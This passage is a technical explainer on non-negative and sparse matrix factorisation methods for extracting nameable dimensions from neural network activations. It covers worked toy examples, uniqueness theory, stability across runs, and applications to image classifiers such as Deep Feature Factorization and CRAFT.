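# Sparse and non-negative matrix factorisation for finding interpretable dimensions in neural representations

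## How a matrix factorisation turns activations into dimensions that can be named

Matrix factorisation is a family of methods that approximate a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller tables. Chemists, geneticists and people who sort documents by topic use it to find a few regularities behind many measurements. Researchers who study neural networks and brains apply it to tables of responses, in which each row represents one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and each column represents one unit of a network or one recording site in a brain. Each entry is an activation, the numerical response of that unit or site to that input. A whole row is the system's representation of the input, the pattern of activity that encodes it.

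Trying to name each unit by reading the table column by column often fails. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the observation that many single units respond in several unrelated contexts, so no short description fits them. A factorisation replaces the units with dimensions that each combine many units, and people can often give these dimensions names such as "dogs", "wheels" or "legal language". How often this is possible depends a good deal on the constraints the researcher puts on the two smaller tables.

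### The two factors, with an example

Call the table X, with n rows for the inputs and d columns for the units. A factorisation looks for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

X ≈ WH

W has n rows and k columns, and H has k rows and d columns. The rank, k, is the number of dimensions the researcher allows. Each row of H is a pattern that lists how strongly each unit takes part in one dimension. The matching column of W holds the loadings, which record how strongly each input expresses that dimension. The formula makes each input's representation a sum of the k patterns, weighted by that input's loadings.

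Take a made-up network of three units and show it four images. Let the two patterns be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

| Image | Responses of the three units | Loading on (1, 1, 0) | Loading on (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Cat | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Car | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Dog in a car | (2, 3, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The last row is 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (2, 3, 2), and the other three can be checked the same way, so two dimensions reproduce the table exactly. The second unit is hard to describe on its own because it responds to all four images. The factorisation splits its response between the two dimensions. Most people would call the first dimension "animal" and the second "car".

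At this size the factors hold more numbers than the table does. But with 10,000 images, 1,000 units and 20 dimensions, the factors hold 220,000 numbers compared with the table's ten million, and someone trying to understand the layer has 20 dimensions to examine.

A row can represent a single position in an image rather than the whole image. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) use one row for every position in every image and one column for each channel of an image network. Each dimension then comes with a map of where it is present in the picture, which makes it much easier to name.

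### Principal component analysis and its cancellations

Principal component analysis (PCA) solves the same approximation problem under a different constraint. It subtracts the mean from each column, then uses the directions along which the inputs vary most as its patterns, all at right angles to one another. The loadings and the entries of the patterns can be positive or negative.

PCA also fits the four images exactly with two dimensions. The mean response is (1.25, 1.75, 1), the first pattern is proportional to (1, 1, 0) and the second to (−1, 1, 4). The response to the car is the mean minus (1, 1, 0) plus a quarter of (−1, 1, 4). The car's zero on the first unit is therefore the sum of three contributions that happen to cancel, 1.25 − 1 − 0.25.

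The first PCA pattern matches the animal pattern, but its loadings are 0.5 for the dog, −0.5 for the cat, −1 for the car and 1 for the dog in a car. The cat's negative loading is hard to interpret as an amount of "animal". PCA also fails to recover the car pattern. The car and animal patterns share the second unit, so they are not orthogonal, and PCA can only return orthogonal patterns.

No other choice of k dimensions reconstructs the centred data with a smaller squared error than PCA's. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also rate PCA as fast, stable and scalable in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals. Critics object to what its dimensions look like.

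### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules out subtraction. The data and both factors may contain no negative numbers, and within that limit one looks for the smallest squared error:

minimise ‖X − WH‖² subject to W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squares of all entries. No general formula yields the answer in one step. In 2000 Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a pair of rules that improve a guess bit by bit. One fills both matrices with random positive numbers and then alternates between

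H ← H ∘ (WᵀX) ⊘ (WᵀWH)

W ← W ∘ (XHᵀ) ⊘ (WHHᵀ)

where ∘ and ⊘ multiply and divide entry by entry. (Lee and Seung put their examples in the columns of the table, so that their W holds the patterns and their H the loadings. The rules have the same form either way.)

In the rule for W, the top of each fraction measures how well a pattern matches the data, and the bottom measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. The loading grows where the reconstruction falls short, because the fraction exceeds 1, and shrinks where it overshoots. If the two patterns of the example stay fixed and the dog starts with loadings (1, 1), the reconstruction is (1, 2, 2). The true response is (2, 2, 0), so the squared error is 5. The fractions are 4/3 and 2/6, so the loadings become 4/3 and 1/3 and the error drops to 1. Another round gives 16/9 and 2/9, with an error of about 0.25, and further rounds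 approach (2, 0). No loading can turn negative, because each step multiplies a positive number by a positive number.

Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises under these update rules. For each update, their proof constructs a simpler function that equals the error at the current values and is never below it elsewhere. The update moves to the lowest point of that function, where the error can be no higher than before. They did not prove that the procedure reaches the best possible answer. The problem is convex in W alone and in H alone but not in both together, so a fit can settle in a local minimum, and different starting values may lead to a different one.

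Banning negative numbers helps produce dimensions that people can name because no pattern can subtract what another adds. A pattern that includes a unit raises that unit's reconstructed response in every input that has the dimension. The factorisation therefore fits better when a pattern includes only units that tend to be active together whenever the dimension is present. Such a dimension is close to the everyday idea of a part, which is either present or absent and adds its own contribution when present.

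The zeros have the same origin. Suppose a fifth image, of a wolf, gives the responses (2, 1, 0), and the two patterns stay fixed. If loadings can be negative, the best ones are 14/9 for "animal" and −1/9 for "car", because subtracting a little of the car pattern reduces the excess on the second unit. NMF doesn't allow negative loadings, so the car loading becomes 0 and the animal loading 3/2. The animal pattern alone now describes the wolf, and the squared error rises only from 0.44 to 0.50.

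The argument describes a tendency that does not hold for every dataset. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, Hoyer used Lee and Seung's face photographs to reproduce their best-known result, in which NMF splits faces into mouths, noses and eyes. On a second set of face photographs that were less carefully aligned, NMF gave patterns that covered the whole face.

### What a sparsity penalty changes

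Sparsity is the property that most loadings are zero or close to it. In plain NMF it is a side effect, and the researcher has no control over how much of it there is. In 2002 Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding*, put an explicit price on it:

minimise ½‖X − WH‖² + λ Σ W subject to W ≥ 0, H ≥ 0 and every pattern having length 1,

where Σ W is the sum of all loadings and λ sets how much accuracy one will give up for smaller loadings. The rule for the loadings changes by a single term, with λ added to the bottom of the fraction:

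W ← W ∘ (XHᵀ) ⊘ (WHHᵀ + λ)

Without the condition on length, one could keep halving all the loadings and doubling all the patterns, which would halve the penalty each time without changing the product WH.

The penalty sets weak loadings to zero. Once the other patterns have accounted for their share of an input, a further pattern gets a loading only if its match with the remainder exceeds λ. The penalty also makes the nonzero loadings smaller than they should be, by exactly λ when an input uses a single pattern.

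The sparsity penalty can also change the patterns themselves, which matters more for naming them. Hoyer built images of 3 × 3 pixels from ten known patterns, six single bars and four double bars. NMF with six dimensions found the six single bars, but with ten dimensions it did not recover even all of those. The penalised version with ten dimensions found all ten patterns. Plain NMF does not need a double-bar pattern, since two single bars already reproduce it perfectly, but the penalty favours one because it replaces two loadings with one.

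The same thing would happen to the dog and the car if a third dimension were allowed. Plain NMF would gain nothing from it because the fit is already exact. With the sparsity penalty, however, adding a pattern for the whole scene "dog in a car" lowers the penalty. If patterns have length 1, the scene needs a single loading of about 4.12, whereas its animal and car loadings add up to about 5.06. A sparse set of dimensions may therefore contain frequent combinations as well as parts, regardless of whether people find "dog in a car" more natural than "dog" plus "car".

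The researcher also has to decide whether the loadings or the patterns should be sparse. In his later paper, Hoyer tried both on the well-aligned faces. Sparse patterns gave local features like those plain NMF had found. Sparse loadings gave whole faces, because each image could use only a few patterns and each pattern had to cover more of the image. On the badly aligned collection, requiring sparse patterns brought the facial parts back. On small patches of natural photographs, plain NMF gave round blobs, while requiring sparse loadings gave oriented edges and lines, much like the features that cells early in the visual system respond to. The data were the same in each comparison, so whether a person would have named a pattern "nose" or "a face", "blob" or "edge", depended on the sparsity setting.

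### Three relatives: semi-NMF, symmetric NMF and sparse autoencoders

NMF needs data without negative numbers. Some network layers supply them, because their units end in a rectifier (ReLU), a function that replaces every negative value with zero. Many others do not. One remedy is to apply a rectifier to the activations before the fit, as Mikriukov and colleagues do, but where a layer does produce negative values this throws part of the representation away. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, relaxed the constraint instead. Their semi-NMF demands non-negative loadings and leaves the patterns free:

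minimise ‖X − WH‖² subject to W ≥ 0 only.

Semi-NMF grew out of clustering. The common k-means method assigns each input to exactly one group and describes it by the group's average. This is equivalent to a factorisation in which each row of the loading matrix W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Semi-NMF lets an input belong to several groups in varying amounts. The algorithm starts from a k-means clustering and adds 0.2 to every entry of W. It then alternates between updating the patterns by ordinary least squares, H = (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀX, and updating the loadings with a multiplicative rule that handles positive and negative terms separately.

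In an example from Ding and colleagues with seven inputs, five measurements and two dimensions, semi-NMF left a residual of 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the best unconstrained factorisation of the same rank. The constraint therefore reduced accuracy negligibly, but it produced no zeros among the fourteen loadings, the smallest of which is 0.11. Patterns with mixed signs can cancel one another, which removes much of the pressure that produced zeros in NMF. An input still never has a negative amount of a dimension, but a dimension can now subtract from measurements as well as add to them. According to Barez and colleagues, work on network activations has nevertheless largely used semi-NMF, because activations can be negative.

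Sometimes there is no table of activations to begin with, only a matrix S that records how similar each input is to each other input. People's judgements of similarity are the obvious case. Symmetric NMF, which Kuang, Ding and Park, in *Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Graph Clustering*, proposed in 2012 as a way to group items, works on such a matrix directly:

minimise ‖S − WWᵀ‖² subject to W ≥ 0.

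W again has a row for each input and a column for each dimension. In the model, the similarity of two inputs is the sum, over dimensions, of the product of their loadings. With the loadings from the table above, dog and cat get a similarity of 2 × 1 = 2, dog and car get 0, and the dog and the dog in a car get 4. There are no unit patterns, so a person has only the loadings to use in naming a dimension. WWᵀ contains no negative numbers, so it cannot reproduce a negative similarity, and Kuang and colleagues advise turning a matrix of mixed signs into a non-negative one beforehand. They also point out that ordinary NMF implicitly measures similarity by the inner product of two representations, while symmetric NMF can be used with whatever measure suits the data.

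The sparse autoencoder (SAE) departs further from the original scheme. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary, "feature" being the usual word for a dimension in this literature. For one representation x, written as a row, it computes

w = ReLU(xE + b), x̂ = wH

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ w, added up over a large set of inputs. Here w is the row of loadings, H again holds the patterns, E and b are the weights and offsets of the encoder, and α plays the part of λ. The rectifier keeps the loadings non-negative. The patterns may have either sign, as in semi-NMF, and Cunningham and colleagues fix their length for the same reason as Hoyer did.

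An SAE usually has more dimensions than the layer has units; in their main comparison Cunningham and colleagues used twice as many. The motive is a hypothesis known as superposition, according to which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. With that many dimensions a small error no longer narrows down the answer, because countless combinations of patterns can reproduce any input. The sparsity penalty has to do the selecting. (Hoyer's bars, with ten ingredients for nine pixels, were already a miniature of this situation.)

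The two methods also differ in the encoder. NMF finds the loadings of a new input by running an optimisation for it, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass, which makes it practical for the very large numbers of activations that a language model produces. However, a single pass can give wrong loadings, as the three-unit network shows. Cunningham and colleagues use the same weights to detect a feature and to rebuild it, so that E = Hᵀ. The animal pattern, scaled to length 1, then gives the car an animal loading of 0.71, because the two patterns share a unit. An offset of −0.71 removes this false loading, but it also lowers the cat's loading from 1.41 to 0.71 and the dog's from 2.83 to 2.12, while the dog in a car keeps the correct value of 2.83. Separate encoder weights would solve the problem in this small example, but no linear encoder can undo the mixing for all inputs once the dimensions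 outnumber the units.

### From a dimension to a label

None of these methods produces names for the dimensions. A person or language model, called the labeller, usually sorts the inputs by their loadings in one column of W, looks at the ones at the top, and writes down what they have in common. This description is the label. Where the patterns refer to something visible, such as positions in an image, the labeller can look at those too.

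In the example, the images of the dog and the dog in a car score highest on the first dimension, with 2 each, followed by the cat with 1 and the car with 0. A labeller who follows the routine correctly will write "dog" if they inspect the top two images, but "animal" if they inspect the top three.

When there are thousands of dimensions, a language model names them. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that also scores each description. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. GPT-4 described the first five features of one layer with about equal confidence, but the scores differed widely. The description about the letter W and words that begin with it scored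 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that the predictions based on it were negatively correlated with the feature's actual activations.

Anyone who reports a named dimension should therefore check whether another run finds the same dimension and whether the label is true of it. NMF, semi-NMF, symmetric NMF and SAEs all normally start from values that involve chance, which are fixed by a number called the seed. A dimension that appears under one seed but not the next is weak evidence about the network or brain that produced the data. The label also needs testing. "Dog" and "animal" both fit the top of the list above but imply different results for the next cat, and only a test on inputs that the labeller has not seen can decide between them.

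## Why repeated fits can give different dimensions

Two fits of the same table from different seeds can differ only in the order or scale of their dimensions, which is harmless. They can also disagree because the table has several factorisations that fit equally well, or because one of the fits stopped at a local minimum. Extra runs help with local minima, but they cannot show which of several equally good factorisations to prefer.

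### Reordering and rescaling

The objective doesn't determine the order or scale of the dimensions. Reordering them leaves the product unchanged, as does doubling a pattern and halving its loadings. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, regard reordering and rescaling as unavoidable and, for most applications, inconsequential. The usual definition of uniqueness therefore ignores them. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call an exact factorisation unique if every other exact factorisation of the same rank differs from it only in the order and positive scaling of its dimensions. In symmetric NMF, only the order is undetermined, because doubling a column of W would quadruple its contribution to WWᵀ.

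These changes mislead only readers who compare "dimension 3" of one run with "dimension 3" of the next, or who compare loadings on two dimensions whose patterns have different lengths.

### One table with many exact answers

Suppose a network has one unit that responds to trees and another that responds to buildings, and show it two photographs. The table of responses is X = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Two dimensions can reproduce it in more than one way:

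| Photograph | Responses | Loadings on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Loadings on (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park with a few houses | (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Street with a few trees | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

In matrix form, these two factorisations are X·I and I·X, where I is the identity matrix. Both have zero error and no negative numbers. A labeller who sees the pure axes would call them "trees" and "buildings" and say that each photograph contains some of both. If the patterns are the mixtures, the natural labels are "park" and "street", and each photograph is an example of exactly one. Infinitely many solutions lie between these two, such as the one with patterns (4, 1) and (1, 4).

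The algebra behind this is short. For any invertible matrix Q,

WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H),

so WQ and Q⁻¹H fit exactly as well as W and H. If negative numbers are allowed, every Q will do. Selke and Balke (2011), in *Extracting Features from Ratings*, met this problem in unconstrained factorisations of film ratings and concluded that the directions of the axes were arbitrary, which made labelling them "a hopeless undertaking". NMF admits only those Q that leave both products non-negative. A matrix and its inverse can both be free of negative numbers only if the matrix merely reorders and rescales, so every other Q subtracts something somewhere. Whether the factors can absorb the subtraction depends on how many zeros they contain. The loadings 2, 1, 1 and 2 contain none, so there is room.

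Adding a photograph of a forest, with responses (1, 0), and one of a bare square, with responses (0, 1), makes the solution unique up to order and scale. The forest gives no response on the building unit. Since non-negative contributions cannot cancel, every pattern present in the forest must be zero on that unit, so one pattern must be a multiple of (1, 0). By the same argument, the square requires the other pattern to be a multiple of (0, 1). The two patterns then determine the loadings. The mixtures no longer work, because the forest would need loadings of 2/3 on "park" and −1/3 on "street".

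### Conditions for a unique answer

Donoho and Stodden describe this geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*. Each input is a point, and the non-negative combinations of the patterns fill a cone. The cone must contain all the points and stay within the region where no coordinate is negative. The park and the street leave a gap between the data and the edge of that region, so many cones meet both conditions. The forest and the square close the gap, which leaves only one possible cone.

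The exact factorisation is unique if both the loadings and the patterns are separable. The loadings are separable if every dimension has at least one input that expresses it alone, and the patterns are separable if every dimension has at least one unit that belongs to it alone. Donoho and Stodden also required separable patterns, but instead of separable loadings they required a collection of inputs that shows every combination of the parts. They tested Lee and Seung's algorithm on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. The algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso violates the conditions because it is in every drawing. Each drawing shows the left arm in exactly one position, so adding the torso to all four left-arm patterns reproduces it perfectly. Adding it to the patterns of any other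 limb, or dividing it among the limbs, works equally well.

Later work asked how far one can weaken separability. Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, proved that uniqueness requires, for every two dimensions, an input that has the first without the second and another that has the second without the first. Suppose that every photograph with a dog also shows grass. Write W₁ and H₁ for the loadings and pattern of "grass", and W₂ and H₂ for those of "dog". Then for a small positive ε,

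W₁H₁ + W₂H₂ = (W₁ − εW₂)H₁ + W₂(H₂ + εH₁),

and no entry on the right is negative. The dog pattern has taken up some grass at no cost in accuracy. The same requirement holds for the patterns, with units in place of inputs.

The condition on zeros in the factors is not enough on its own, but Laurberg and colleagues also proved that the factorisation is unique if one factor is separable and the other meets a somewhat stronger version of the condition. The data need not contain zeros. One of their examples is a 6 × 6 table of rank 3 with only positive entries and a unique factorisation.

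In *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014) gave a condition that does not require pure inputs and also covers symmetric NMF. With three dimensions, rescaling each input's loadings to add up to 1 places the inputs in a triangle whose corners represent pure inputs. Separability requires a point at every corner, but the weaker condition, called "sufficiently scattered", only requires the points to enclose the circle that touches all three sides, apart from some borderline cases. If both the loadings and the patterns meet this condition, the factorisation is unique. The condition still requires many zeros. According to *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), each of the k dimensions must be absent from at least k − 1 inputs. Large factorisations are also hard to check for this property, since Huang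 and colleagues showed that the check is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Some dimensions can also be unique when others are not. Gillis and Rajkó proved that a dimension's pattern is unique if some input expresses only that dimension and the other patterns are linearly independent when restricted to the units with zero weight in that pattern. So it makes sense to report stability for each dimension separately.

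### What sparsity adds

Zeros in the data limit the possible factorisations. When a unit is silent for some input, every dimension present in that input must leave the unit out, as in the forest example. Gillis (2012), in *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing*, uses this to explain why sparser tables tend to have fewer solutions. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), usually only one of the two factors is sparse enough in practice to meet the scattering condition, so people add sparsity penalties.

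A penalty can select one of several equally good fits, but which one it selects depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. In the example of the two photographs, Hoyer's penalty on the loadings, with every pattern scaled to length 1, selects "park" and "street". The loadings on these patterns add up to 2√5, or about 4.47, while those on "trees" and "buildings" add up to 6. No exact solution has a smaller total, because the loadings of an input can never add up to less than the length of its response vector. They reach that minimum only if a pattern points in exactly the same direction as the response vector, so the penalised solution is unique. A penalty on the patterns, with the loadings held to a fixed length, selects "trees" and "buildings" just as reliably.

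### Assumptions that activations may violate

Natural photographs rarely show one thing alone. Dogs often appear with grass and cars with roads, so the pure inputs that separability requires may be missing. Even the weaker requirement, that some inputs contain one without the other, may fail. A unit with a constant background response behaves like the torso. Many networks also use smooth activation functions, whose outputs are seldom exactly zero.

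Real data never fit the model exactly. Laurberg and colleagues proved that if the clean table has a unique factorisation, small disturbances cause only small errors in the factors. A failure of the additive model does more damage than noise alone. To test this, Laurberg and colleagues built images from pictures of a man, a dog and the sun, then reduced the values where the man and dog overlapped, as happens when one object hides another. When the reduction was large enough, NMF found the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself. With random noise of the same size, it found three noisy but recognisable pictures. Units that saturate, or that respond to a combination of features, depart from additivity in a similar way.

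The theorems do not apply to semi-NMF. Its patterns may have either sign, so any invertible Q without negative entries turns one solution into another, because WQ stays non-negative and Q⁻¹H is unrestricted. Donoho and Stodden had already noted that non-negative loadings alone never single out one answer. If repeated semi-NMF fits agree, the agreement must come partly from the algorithm and its starting point, such as the k-means clustering that Ding and colleagues use.

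Most of the results also assume that the number of dimensions equals the table's linear-algebra rank. *Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables* (2026) points out that separability no longer guarantees uniqueness without further assumptions when there are more dimensions than that. Sparse autoencoders usually have more dimensions than the rank by design, and a section below covers their measured stability.

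### Local minima

Even when the best factorisation is unique, the algorithm may not find it. Finding the best NMF is NP-hard in general, although *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for separable tables. The usual iterative updates are not guaranteed to find the best factorisation. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (2014) reports a small demonstration with five random starts. For a regularised form of PCA, all five reached the same error. For NMF, three reached the same error, another reached a somewhat lower error, and the last reached a substantially higher error.

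This difficulty can arise even in simple data. *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (2025) constructs tables of separate blocks, where the correct factorisation is obvious by eye, and proves that a fit can still get stuck before reaching it. The non-negativity constraint causes the problem, and blocks of very unequal size make it worse.

With clean data, the errors show why fits disagree. "Trees" and "park" fit equally well, whereas a fit stuck in a poor local minimum has a higher error than the others and can be discarded. With noisy data, these cases are harder to tell apart. Mahner, Lam and colleagues fit a form of symmetric NMF in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (2026), and warn that different starts may reach distinct but similarly good minima. Gillis and Rajkó add that reruns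 can reveal that a solution is not unique but cannot, in general, find all the alternatives.

### Matching the dimensions of two runs

Measuring stability requires matching the dimensions of one run to those of another. Researchers usually compare two columns of loadings or two patterns by their cosine similarity, which is their inner product after scaling both to length 1, or by their correlation, which also subtracts the mean. Two dimensions count as the same if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

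A high cosine between non-negative dimensions is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. Two long, unrelated columns of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75 and a correlation near zero. In the example, the patterns for "trees", (1, 0), and "park", (2, 1), have a cosine of 0.89. With a threshold of 0.8, the two competing solutions would count as a successful replication.

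The matching rule matters as well. Suppose two runs with three dimensions each give these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Best-match scoring pairs each dimension of run A with the most similar dimension in run B, even if another dimension already has that match. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and with a threshold of 0.8 all three count as found. One-to-one matching uses each dimension only once. The standard method for this, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.30, and only two of the three pairs pass the threshold.

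Best match does not show that B2 has no counterpart in run A, although it would also give two out of three if scored from B's side. One-to-one matching counts A1 as lost, even though A1 has a match at 0.90, because pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with nothing better than 0.20. The resulting count is reasonable for the run as a whole but can be misleading about a single dimension. This affects the reappearance rate, the share of repeated fits in which a sufficiently similar dimension turns up.

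Matching also inflates the similarity between runs, because any matching rule selects the pairs that look most alike, partly by luck. Mahner and colleagues correct for this with split-half reliability. They divide the inputs at random into two halves, match the dimensions of two runs on one half, and measure their agreement on the other. They average over all pairs of 30 runs and over 100 random splits, then apply the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a correlation r into 2r/(1 + r). The result exceeded 0.82 on every dataset they tried, including human judgements, brain recordings and the activations of an image network. The formula comes from psychological testing, where longer tests are more reliable. Comparing two runs on more inputs does not in itself make them agree better, so the value before applying the formula is more cautious, at about 0.69 for a result of 0.82.

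### Consensus over runs

After many runs, a researcher still has to report one set of dimensions. Averaging the runs is risky because it can introduce error even when each run fits the data exactly. If the two exact solutions for the park and the street are aligned and averaged, both factors become [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]. Their product is [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]], which is wrong by 0.5 in every entry. For this reason, Mahner and colleagues report the most central of their 30 runs.

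Biologists often pool the runs instead. The method in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity* repeats NMF with different seeds, scales all patterns to length 1 and puts them in one list. It then drops every pattern that lies far, on average, from its nearest neighbours. This removes patterns that turned up only once and keeps those that many runs found, because they have close neighbours.

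Another approach compares how the runs group the inputs. For each pair of inputs, it records the share of runs that put both in the same group. If the runs agree, nearly all these shares are close to 0 or 1. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, a review from computational biology, states that 50 to 200 runs are usually enough.

A consensus score needs a baseline, because random data can give stable results too. *A computational approach for the functional classification of the epigenome* ran NMF with different numbers of dimensions on chemical marks along the genome of human stem cells and on random data. Stability on the real data first rose at four dimensions, but it was significantly higher than on the random data only from seven upwards, and the study used seven.

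### What a stable dimension is evidence of

When different seeds give the same dimension, that rules out chance in the starting values as its cause, but the method's constraints could still have produced it. PCA gives the same patterns on every run, apart from their signs, so it would miss the car pattern in the dog-and-car network every time. The sparsity penalty also produced "park" and "street" on every run, although "trees" and "buildings" fit the table just as well.

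The inputs are another possible cause. Adding two photographs made "trees" and "buildings" the only solution, though the network had not changed. Adding units can make "park" and "street" the only solution instead. If we record two more units from the same network, one that responds only to the park and one that responds only to the street, the table for the two original photographs becomes [[2, 1, 1, 0], [1, 2, 0, 1]]. By the argument that fixed the patterns before, the loadings must now be pure, which leaves only "park" and "street". Preprocessing can also change the result. *Impact of the Choice of Normalization Method on Molecular Cancer Class Discovery* finds that the grouping of samples depends on the normalisation method as well as on the random start. Testing for these effects requires refitting on other inputs, other units or differently scaled data, because changing the seed leaves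 all three the same.

Finding a convincing label for a dimension does not replace testing its stability. Mahner and colleagues caution that if the rank is set too high, the extra dimensions may model noise and still look coherent. Selke and Balke suspect that people, given enough time, can find a fitting label for almost any dimension. Their example is a dimension of film ratings that earlier researchers had named "NOT Monty Python".

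## NMF on the activations of image classifiers and of AlphaZero

The image classifiers of the 2010s were mostly convolutional networks, whose layers usually end in a rectifier. The rectifier makes their activations non-negative, so NMF can be applied to them directly, and the many exact zeros help narrow down the possible factorisations. For layers with negative activations, *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a study of large vision models, uses semi-NMF and the related convex NMF instead.

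### Deep Feature Factorization

*Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applied NMF to small sets of related photographs. For each photograph, a convolutional layer outputs a block of h × w × c numbers, where h and w are the height and width of a coarse grid laid over the picture and c is the number of channels. Each channel measures how strongly one visual pattern is present at each grid position. In VGG-19, a classifier used in the paper, the deepest convolutional layer turns a 224 × 224 pixel picture into a 14 × 14 × 512 block.

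NMF takes a table as input, so Collins and colleagues make every grid position a row and every channel a column. One picture gives 196 rows of 512 numbers, and five pictures stacked together give 980 rows. The table doesn't record where in a picture a row came from, so shuffling the rows would leave the patterns NMF finds unchanged.

After the fit, each column of loadings holds one number for every grid position in every picture. Splitting the column into five pieces, one per picture, reshaping each piece into a 14 × 14 grid and enlarging it to the size of the photograph gives a heat map of that dimension in each picture. NMF does not favour connected regions, so when a heat map covers a whole head or leg, the grouping comes from the activations.

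Collins and colleagues then raised the rank. In photographs of a gymnast, a single dimension covered most of her body. Two dimensions separated her midsection from her limbs, three also separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. They fitted each rank separately, and NMF does not force the dimensions at rank 3 to subdivide those at rank 2. The orderly splitting therefore suggests that the activations form nested clusters. The method also found sensible parts in pictures of pyramids and of the Taj Mahal, neither of which was a class the network had learned. But Collins and colleagues show only one fit per rank for these sets, without repeats from other seeds, and another seed might have divided the gymnast differently.

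To label the dimensions, Collins and colleagues outlined the parts of each object by hand. They marked the hottest quarter of all pixels on each dimension's heat maps and named the dimension after every part that the marked pixels covered by more than half. One dimension could therefore be labelled "torso/back/head". This rule is easy to repeat, but it can only assign the names of parts that someone has already chosen to outline. Marking a fixed quarter of the pixels also limits the scores. They measured the overlap between a dimension and its parts as the area they share divided by the area they cover together, so an object that fills half of the total picture area cannot score above 50%. With one dimension, the overlap with the whole object was 65% for elephants and 41% for the Taj Mahal.

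### NMF against PCA and k-means

Collins and colleagues chose NMF over PCA because PCA's positive and negative contributions cancel. *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) tested that choice. It introduced ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations), a framework in which researchers can change the method that compresses a layer's activations while keeping everything else the same. "Invertible" means that they can rebuild the activations from the dimensions and run the network's remaining layers on them. A method's fidelity is how closely the resulting predictions match the original ones.

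PCA had the highest fidelity, followed closely by NMF, and k-means had the lowest, which is roughly the order you would expect from their constraints. But NMF's dimensions were the most interpretable when people had to label them. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) also rates ICE's dimensions above earlier concept vectors on both fidelity and interpretability, though Miller had worked on ICE too. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise describes NMF as a compromise that reconstructs less well than PCA and is less sparse than k-means, but produces particularly interpretable concepts.

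Fidelity and interpretability don't measure whether a dimension would reappear in another run. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) compared the stability of K-means, NMF and PCA by refitting each method on different subsets of the data, using the second-to-last layer of three classifiers. K-means and NMF were the most stable, while PCA was highly unstable.

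PCA gives the same patterns on every run only if the data stay the same. If two directions carry almost equal variance, leaving out a few photographs can rotate both of them, so that the cat-and-dog direction in one subset becomes a mixture in the next. The experiment varied the data but not the random seed, so it does not measure how often NMF's dimensions reappear from a different random start.

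### CRAFT, step by step

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) built the factorisation into a longer procedure that explains one class of one classifier at a time. Most of their examples come from ResNet50V2, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The method first collects the pictures that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network's decisions rather than the human labels. It then cuts random crops from these pictures and enlarges each crop to the network's input size. An earlier method, ACE, cut pictures into irregular segments and filled the surroundings with a uniform value, which introduced artefacts. Crops are a less unusual input, since many networks are trained on them.

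Next they record the activations for each crop and average every channel over all grid positions. Each row of the table therefore represents a whole crop, whereas Collins and colleagues used a row for each position. They run NMF with 25 dimensions and name dimensions from the crops that load highest on them. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues write that the concepts "seem to be" the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For a new picture, they keep the patterns fixed and solve for the non-negative loadings that fit best.

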